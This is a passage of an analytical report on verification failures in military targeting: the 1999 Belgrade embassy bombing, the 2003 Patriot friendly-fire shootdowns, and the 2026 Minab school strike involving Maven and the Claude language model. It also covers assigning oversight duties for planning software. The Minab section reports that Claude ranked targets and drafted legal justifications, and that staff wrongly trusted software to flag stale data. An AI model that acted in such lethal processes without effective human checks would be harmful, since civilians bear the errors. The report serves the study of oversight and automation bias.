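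Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the proposal, but nobody presented or asked about the method used to locate the target. The target folder sent to the military contained no warning that the position was uncertain. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre testified that the officers who approved targets normally asked whether a target was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and what else the bombs might damage, but not whether its position was correct. Hamre thought, in hindsight, that senior officers would have challenged the position if the folder had described the method.

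### Reviews that used the same data

European Command, the American headquarters in charge, checked the target by comparing the coordinates on its data sheet with those in a military database. But an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the government's mapmaker, had entered the information in that database, and the review never went back to the street address. Tenet and Pickering both called the process circular. The check could have caught a typing error, but not coordinates that belonged to the wrong building.

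Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals, schools and other protected places near the target. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it, including the "no-hit" list meant to prevent such an attack, still had the old address, some four miles away. Pickering admitted that the target databases and the no-hit list had not been built independently, so the old address appeared in both.

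Satellite images were a separate source that could have contradicted the databases. Analysts saw no flags, seals or other markings in them. But from above, an embassy without a visible flag looks much like any other office building, so the images were consistent with either. The analysts were also looking for possible damage to the neighbours, and nobody had asked them to identify the building.

Better evidence was easy to find. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, its address was in the telephone book, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct location, although nobody had copied it into the databases. Some government employees knew where the embassy was, but they weren't asked because nobody thought the target had anything to do with China.

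One intelligence officer did question the target. He had come across the proposal by chance and remembered reading that the directorate was a block from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

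He found out when he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, hours before the attack. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to, so he called another officer in Naples, who told him that the bomber was already on its way. According to the CIA testimony, people in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. Memories of the call differ. Nobody took the problem to a senior manager who might have stopped the attack.

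This was the only independent check, and it depended on one officer's memory and free time. He had no assigned part in the review, so nobody was waiting for his answer. A target could proceed through the review with an unresolved question about its location.

A good record had made the reviewers less suspicious. Pickering said that everyone trusted the procedure because so many earlier locations had been right. Hamre told the committee that the embassy was the only case, among about 900 targets, in which the system had identified the wrong building, a success rate of 99.9 per cent. That figure may be too high. NATO had caused unintended damage on 30 occasions. Investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of them, and another three were attacks on the wrong target through human error. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how serious an error is.

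### China's objection and the CIA's penalties

China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) gives five reasons. The ministry argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. It said that choosing an air target with a method meant for soldiers in the field made no sense. It also said that the Americans updated their databases often and kept targets separate from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable that every review had missed the error.

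The ministry repeated its rejection in April 2000, in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000). It said that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and appeared on American maps, and that the directorate was half a kilometre away in a building that looked completely different.

The failure of several reviews is poor evidence of a deliberate attack, because the reviews were not independent. Reviewers who look up the same wrong record will all miss the error. This does not prove that the bombing was an accident, and the detailed account of how it happened comes from the government that carried it out.

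The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. Before the committee, Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence and Hamre for the bombing. It took longer to settle which individuals had failed at which task. In October 1999, five months after the attack, the CIA's accountability board sent the agency's inspector general a list of questions, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The board still wanted to know who normally assigned the work, how it was normally reviewed, and whether anyone had passed on doubts about the location.

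The CIA announced its penalties in April 2000. Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000), written for Voice of America, reported that the agency dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers. The punishments ranged from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, which barred recipients from raises and promotions for a year. China's foreign ministry counted eight officers, not seven. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* adds that Tenet singled out for praise an official who had raised concerns early on.

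A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men told Voice of America that they were scapegoats for a system's failure. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports that another CIA employee sued, saying that the agency had "falsely blamed" him and that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade. His lawsuit gave him an interest in that account, but Tenet and Pickering had also said that officials should have asked such people.

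After the bombing, intelligence agencies set up faster procedures for urgent database updates. Government departments had to report whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved, and the United States planned to ask other governments to help locate their buildings in future wars. These measures would probably have prevented this attack, because a correct record would have shown the embassy at the target's coordinates. They would not have helped if the officer's lines had led to an ordinary block of flats, because it would not have been on a list of embassies.

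Hamre suggested a more general remedy. Each target folder could describe how the analyst had located the target, with stricter standards for an office building in a city than for an oil refinery, which is easy to recognise from the air. A reviewer could then see when a position was only an estimate, whatever building stood there.

### 2003: two aircraft that looked like missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and recommends or starts an attack. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, but Patriot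 works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the Army never fully grasped this difference.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on their screen and seemed to be heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic identification request but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

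The US and British investigations both found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew fired in accordance with existing procedures. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) listed eight contributory factors, most of them safeguards that worked only if another safeguard did.

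| Safeguard | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's classification rules | Friendly aircraft answering the identification signal | The Tornado was silent, and its descent fitted the rules for a missile |
| Encrypted identification signal | A working transponder, or a cockpit warning if it failed | The transponder probably lost power without warning the crew |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery receiving the right codes | Nobody had loaded the codes |
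| Procedures for an aircraft that cannot identify itself | The aircrew knowing about the fault | The aircrew flew the normal route home |
| Battalion headquarters' wider view of the airspace | Working data and voice links | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | Training in false alarms and local threats | The crew had trained on generic threats and learned to trust the system |

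The classification rules were broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles around the world. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad rules do less harm when friendly aircraft reliably identify themselves, but the software also used the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a missile. One electrical fault could therefore both remove the evidence that the Tornado was friendly and make it look more like an enemy weapon.

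The missing codes may not have been decisive. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered an unencrypted signal either. The inquiry still counted the lack of codes as a factor because it made the accident more likely.

The aircrew had little reason to suspect a fault. The transponder had passed a ground test before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any signal during the mission. Correct switch settings do not prove that a transponder is replying, which can be confirmed only by receiving its reply elsewhere. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing this after take-off by having every aircraft exchange signals with a control authority. He also wanted the cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure.

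After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so the software could stay in automatic mode without firing. A few days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, it fired.

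There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own sensor searched for a target near the end of the flight and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot was killed. The new precaution had put a person back into the decision, but it worked only if that person remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

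### What designers and crews left to each other

The Patriot crews' training reflected decisions that other people had made years earlier. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a gap between designers and users much like the one in the brigade's fuel plan. The designers expected operators to handle whatever the software could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them in the time available, or how to train people for them.

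Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Its developers looked for technical solutions but did not fully fix the problem, and the test findings never made it into the crews' training or procedures. The Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it became more confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. The developers and the Army had each left the doubtful cases to the other. The Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions, where they practised set drills more than judgement.

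In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own recollection, but other inquiries support much of his diagnosis. An Army lessons briefing said electronic identification had "low reliability" and some air-defence skills had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

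The Pentagon's scientific advisers, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that the encrypted identification signal had performed very poorly in the war. They were puzzled that nobody had fixed this weakness, since many training exercises had shown it. They also found that links between air-defence systems were often missing, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", even though people tended to assume that the systems were sharing what they saw.

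The advisers judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

With so many friendly aircraft, a very small error rate can produce a large share of wrong shots. Let S be the number of friendly sorties, r the chance that the system fires on any one of them, and M the number of real missiles it engages. The share of its engagements that hit a friendly aircraft is

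S × r / (S × r + M).

American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so r was about one in 20,500. (The true r was somewhat higher, because many sorties never came within range of a Patriot battery.) The units also engaged nine missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew told only how rarely the system attacks friendly aircraft would trust its next missile warning far too much.

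After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the crews launched no more missiles in that war. The restriction was still in place in 2017, although Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to wait for permission. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, changing the software, displays and training to support that control, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

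The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the software's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced something they had not practised.

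### From a missile battery to a planning staff

Patriot is a decision aid for engagements, not a planning tool. It uses a radar and fixed rules to help a crew decide within about a minute whether to fire at one object, while a planning staff usually has hours. The need for speed justifies an automatic mode during a heavy missile attack, but it seldom applies to a supply annex. It could apply to planning if software proposed thousands of targets and a commander wanted to strike them the same day.

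Some lessons do carry over. Patriot's rules covered missiles from around the world, much as the fuel program's default covered tanks on any road. Somebody had to adapt both programs to local conditions, and a headquarters can ask who did so and when. It can also ask the software's maker for a list of known faults and include them in its training, which the Army did not do with Patriot's misclassifications.

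A mistake like the order to bring launchers to ready could also happen with planning software that acts as well as advises. For example, an officer might mark a convoy schedule "final" to stop colleagues from editing it, and the program might then send the orders to the drivers. The officer would have approved a movement without knowing it. Staff need to know what each button does, and a program that asks for a separate confirmation before it issues orders makes the mistake less likely.

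CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's combat system, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The same planning program may therefore work well in one headquarters and less well in another with different training and rules.

### The three cases side by side

| | Gulf deployment, 1990 | Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Patriot, 2003 |
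|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | JOPES could not schedule the early airlift without complete movement data | Databases matched the target's coordinates and listed the embassy's old address | Software classified two friendly aircraft or false signals as missiles |
| What people believed | The data would be ready before a war | Somebody had located the target properly, and the databases would reveal any embassy | The classification was reliable, and friendly aircraft would identify themselves |
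| Missing check | Units confirming their movement records | Confirming the building from a separate source | Confirming the track through other sensors or headquarters |
| What changed | Transportation Command gained peacetime authority | Faster database updates and reports of embassy moves | Tighter control of firing and some new training |

The planners of 1990 had the least information of the three groups, but they were also the least likely to be misled, because they could see that a table was missing and had to find the answer another way. In Belgrade in 1999 the staff had coordinates that matched, and in 2003 the crews had a clear symbol on a screen, so neither group had an obvious reason to look further.

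Both groups also treated missing information as evidence. Reviewers concluded that there was no embassy at the site because the database did not list one, and the Patriot system counted the lack of a transponder signal as a sign of a missile. An outdated record or a broken transponder would have left the same information missing.

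## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's military. The building had once been part of the base, and American targeting records still listed it that way, although a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years.

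The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had concluded within two weeks that the United States was responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted that conclusion, and United Nations investigators have since found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The full investigation was still unpublished in October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what the public knows about the targeting therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

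### The strike and the death toll

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and that when the school's staff heard the news, they phoned parents and asked them to pick up their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father had left with his ten-year-old son about ten minutes before he heard the explosions.

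*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's main investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that two missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school itself, but its analysis of satellite images showed strikes on at least five buildings in the compound.

Reported death tolls differ. Straight Arrow News cites figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International, while the Associated Press cites Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts.

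| Who counted | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |

Part of the gap may come from different uses of the number 168. State media first gave it as the total death toll, while other reports give it as the number of children killed, plus 14 teachers. The Airwars figure is the best documented because the group has identified 157 people by name. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff.

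### How the school stayed on file as a naval base

The building's change of use was visible in satellite images. The New York Times compared images from different years and found that a fence had gone up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school was also easy to find online (Reuters, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

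The missiles at Minab hit the building listed in the target file, but the description of that building was wrong. Comparing the coordinates with a map could not have revealed the error, because the coordinates were correct. In Belgrade in 1999, by contrast, an intelligence officer had the right organisation but worked out the wrong location for it.

The military's authoritative source for such descriptions, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Government auditors had already described MIDB in 2020 as unable to meet current needs.

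In 2019 an analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes at Minab and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the remarks never reached military commanders. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated MIDB. Whether those reviewers could see the analyst's remarks is not public.

Communicating the doubts about the Belgrade target depended on one officer reaching Naples by telephone. The Minab remarks had been available in writing for seven years, but apparently nobody was assigned to read them and correct the record. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years after the warning.

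The age of the satellite images may not fully explain the mistake. Targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, according to a New York Times report cited by Bloomberg. That would date them to about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed the school's painted walls and play markings. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, says the officials' images did not show the school. They may have been older or less clear than the commercial image, or they may have shown the school without anyone recognising it.

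Staff also check targets against a no-strike list of protected places. But Pentagon doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one missing update can make both checks fail, much as the Chinese embassy's old address did in 1999. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date.

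Several organisations could have corrected the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB, sent Central Command data that coded the building as a military target. Officers there created the coordinates and were responsible for checking the data they received. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with newer imagery. The New York Times reports that people sometimes skip this verification in the first days of a war, and that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

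### A thousand targets in a day

The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. Much of the work of preparing the target lists took several minutes in Maven, whereas it had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Someone entered the Minab site, still under its old label, along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

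Maven remained central to the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems, so a commander could identify a target, choose how to attack it and act on that choice in one program. Using one system saves time, but it gives staff fewer chances to notice that two sources disagree.

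Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of its role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. What Claude produced about the school, if anything, is not public.

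The military also had warnings that many of its records were old. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the targeting databases and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the mistake, an account Cohen later repeated in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site before the attack began.

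That order of work makes sense for a missile launcher, which may have moved since yesterday, but it is riskier for buildings, which can change use without moving. The alerts about old records would not have helped much in choosing which buildings to recheck, because if most fixed targets carried one, the school would not have stood out.

Checking every target was possible with enough people or enough notice. At half an hour per target, six people working twelve-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 in a week. The whole campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, which 15 people could have checked at the same rate.

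Someone can look at a recent image and search for the site online in half an hour, and at Minab that would probably have been enough. Gathering new intelligence takes longer. When the military updated several thousand old target records for North Korea, starting in 2017, the critical ones took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The United States also chose when to begin. According to The Free Press Journal, Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office until 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan.

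There was another chance to find the error under joint doctrine. After a command has assembled its target list, the commander can order additional vetting, in which reviewers look at new imagery and any disagreement over what a target is. This might have brought up the remarks from 2019. The review is optional, but a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but whether it ordered this additional review remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

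### What the staff expected of Maven

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff members expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about possible targets. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

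If the officials are right, this was mutual reliance, as in the brigade's fuel plan. Palantir left the accuracy of the records to the military, while some of the military expected Palantir's software to find the inaccurate ones. The company's statement and the officials' account can both be true, since Maven may have worked as intended and its users may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it.

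The two sides were in contact through Palantir employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. These employees had high-level security clearances, and some were former senior officers. According to the Los Angeles Times, their role was to keep the software working.

The evidence for the staff's expectation is still thin. Bloomberg's account attributes it only to "some" staff, without giving a number, and does not establish that any of them handled the Minab target. Staff under investigation also have a reason to say they trusted the software, and Palantir has a commercial reason to deny responsibility. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators reviewed databases, messages and computer logs and found that the people involved were highly confident the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. People that confident might not have rechecked the site, whatever they believed about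 Maven.

If the targeting systems already carried alerts about old records, as CNN reported, the staff did not need Maven to discover that the information was stale. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one program but not in another, or senior commanders saw them and the staff below did not. Misunderstanding what Maven checks and disregarding a warning need different remedies. A clear list of Maven's checks would correct the misunderstanding, but it would not stop a commander who has read a warning and decides to go ahead.

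### The review that did not happen

Civilian-harm staff could have looked beyond the target analyst's question of whether the naval base was still a valid target. These specialists map the civilians around a site, estimate how many may be present and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon built up this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Its 2022 action plan contained more than 100 measures and required civilian-harm teams at the combatant commands, according to Just Security. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, adds that the plan called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack.

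Soon after taking office in 2025, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, asked the top commanders about cutting the programme. They advised him to keep it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Pentagon then cut about 90 per cent of the staff, who had once numbered around 200. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

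Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. At half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a little over four days, while one person would have needed six weeks.

In an evaluation dated 13 May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had made progress on the programme until 2025 and had then effectively begun shutting parts of it down, possibly in breach of federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In May 2025 the Pentagon also asked Congress to repeal the programme's legal basis, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

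The inspector general considered the cuts so severe that the United States could not adequately protect civilians in conflict zones or track harm to them, according to an August article in The Intercept (2026). An earlier Intercept article (2026) reported that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. It also quoted a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, who called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

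The report evaluated the programme rather than the strike, so it does not establish whether a full team would have found the school. A full team might have, because people who map civilian life would probably consult public sources, and the school had a website. Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the civilian-protection centre's work on updating the no-strike lists.

However, the building kept its military label throughout the programme's better years, from 2022 to early 2025. Bryant's complaint about the no-strike list also predates the cuts. A full team would have improved the chance of catching the error, but the officials Bloomberg cited could not say whether it would have been enough.

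### Human error or software

In March, before most of these details were public, the news site Semafor published a different explanation. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. According to the article, the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. On this view, AI might even have prevented the strike, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

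Other early reports were similar. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

The evidence supports much of this explanation. The label was wrong years before the war, and people had several chances to correct it. Nothing public shows that Maven or Claude mistook a picture of the school for a naval building. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

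But Semafor's sources mainly explained how the error got into the target list. Bloomberg's also explained why nobody removed it, and reliance on software may have been part of the reason. Albergotti writes that people would normally review a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for comparison by image-analysis software. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for the Minab target.

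The public evidence does not show whether a reviewer's reliance on Maven was one of the causes of the strike. A reviewer may have skipped a new satellite image they would otherwise have opened, because they assumed Maven had already compared it with the old one. Relying on Maven would then have been one of the causes, even though the program had done everything its makers promised. Or the reviewer may have been so sure of the record that no image seemed necessary, in which case Maven would have made no difference at that point.

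It is just as hard to say how much the software contributed to the haste. People demanded the large first assault, but without Maven the staff might have had to strike fewer targets or begin later. At Hamre's rate for 1999, one wrong building in about 900 targets, there would have been about one such error in the first day's strikes on Iran and about 14 among the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days. One such error is therefore not enough to show that targeting had become less accurate, and the actual number of these errors in Iran is unknown.

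### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

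A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks have already caught some anomalies. Palantir was therefore able to build the kind of check some of the staff had expected, but this does not mean its contract required one before the strike.

At a site like Minab, the software might compare the military record with a public map that shows a school or a recent picture that shows a playground. It would flag the conflict, and an analyst who agreed could have the building taken off the strike list. But MIDB, the authoritative database, would still list a naval base because Maven cannot correct it. If the flag stays inside Maven, it could be correct but in the wrong system, as the remarks of 2019 were. Somebody has to send the correction to the people who maintain the MIDB record, and they have to accept it. Until then, another headquarters that uses MIDB will get the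 old label, and so may the next target list.

There are good reasons not to let the software change the database itself. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could set up a website for a fake school or paint a playground beside a missile store. An automatic correction would spread such a deception to every system that uses the record. Human review prevents that but takes time, and MIDB is already out of date partly because people have not kept up with it.

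Flags can save a lot of work. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. That makes about 54 flags, four of them correct. People can examine all 54 in 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But the software misses the fifth civilian building, and staff who assume that every unflagged target is sound will leave it on the list.

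Staff who expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence before the strike were apparently mistaken. It now detects some, but staff still need to know which sources it compares and how recent they are. It could still miss a change in a building's use if there was no visible alteration or public listing.

Senior officials may also reverse some of the staff cuts. In August, Defense One reported that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead them to restore part of the civilian-harm programme. More reviewers would help with both flagged and unflagged targets. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead in February despite alerts that the records were old. They could also go ahead despite the new flags, unless a flagged target has to stay off the strike list until somebody resolves the conflict.

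## Who is assigned to check what

Before the Minab strike, two organisations shared the job of keeping and checking target records, yet some staff expected the software to find outdated ones. A headquarters can prevent that misunderstanding by assigning each check to someone before planning begins and telling everyone else who that is. Military rules already require some of this, but they are much more thorough for weapons than for planning software.

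### Six duties and their usual holders

The data owner is normally responsible for keeping the source data current. The owner might be an engineer section for a list of bridges, or an intelligence agency for a file on a foreign building. The owner also has to accept corrections from outside, such as from a patrol that finds a bridge destroyed.

A test authority is responsible for testing the software and should be independent of the company that sells it. For the brigade's fuel plan, a tester could have entered the same distance twice, once by road and once across country, and seen that the program gave the same figure both times.

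The vendor has to state the software's limits, because its engineers know which comparisons the program makes and which default values it uses. But vendors usually deal with a programme office, the part of the military that buys and manages a system, rather than with planners. If the vendor tells the programme office that the fuel rate assumes travel on roads, and the office files the message without passing it on, the vendor has done its duty but no planner knows about the limit.

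A staff section checks each output, such as a march table or a supply annex, and the commander approves the plan.

Somebody also has to stop the use of software that proves unreliable. A commander can do this in one headquarters, but usually only the programme office can withdraw a program everywhere. If a brigade discovers a wrong fuel rate and corrects only its own table, the program will give the next brigade the same wrong rate.

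### Directive 3000.09 and planning software

The main American rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers most of these duties in detail for weapons. One under secretary oversees testing during development, and the director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for tests in realistic conditions. Both work with the armed service concerned to monitor whether a change in the weapon or its surroundings requires new tests. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

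The directive's rule about displays is relevant to mutual reliance because it requires the controls of an autonomous weapon to make clear to trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A fuel program built to that standard would tell the planner to adjust the consumption rate for the terrain.

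However, the directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a program that drafts a supply annex or schedules a convoy. Targeting software is harder to classify. A program that proposes targets for a staff officer to examine probably falls outside the directive too, but software that sends a target straight to a missile launcher might count as part of a weapon.

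*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues for a broader definition that would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring some targeting programs under the directive's testing rules, but it would not cover fuel tables and might still exempt a program that leaves the decision to a commander.

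The directive also contains little about AI itself. It requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons, but it does not specify the tests. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* slightly overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require notification of waivers under the directive. The directive covers only weapons, so the provision would not require notification if an office skipped testing a planning tool.

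Newer targeting doctrine may make the duty to stop the software more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article, reports on an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes a future shift from systems in which people start each action to systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If the shift happens, a planner who now checks a target before anything happens would have to notice an error in time to interrupt the software, as the Patriot crews had to in automatic mode.

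### Thirty days to adopt a model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release.

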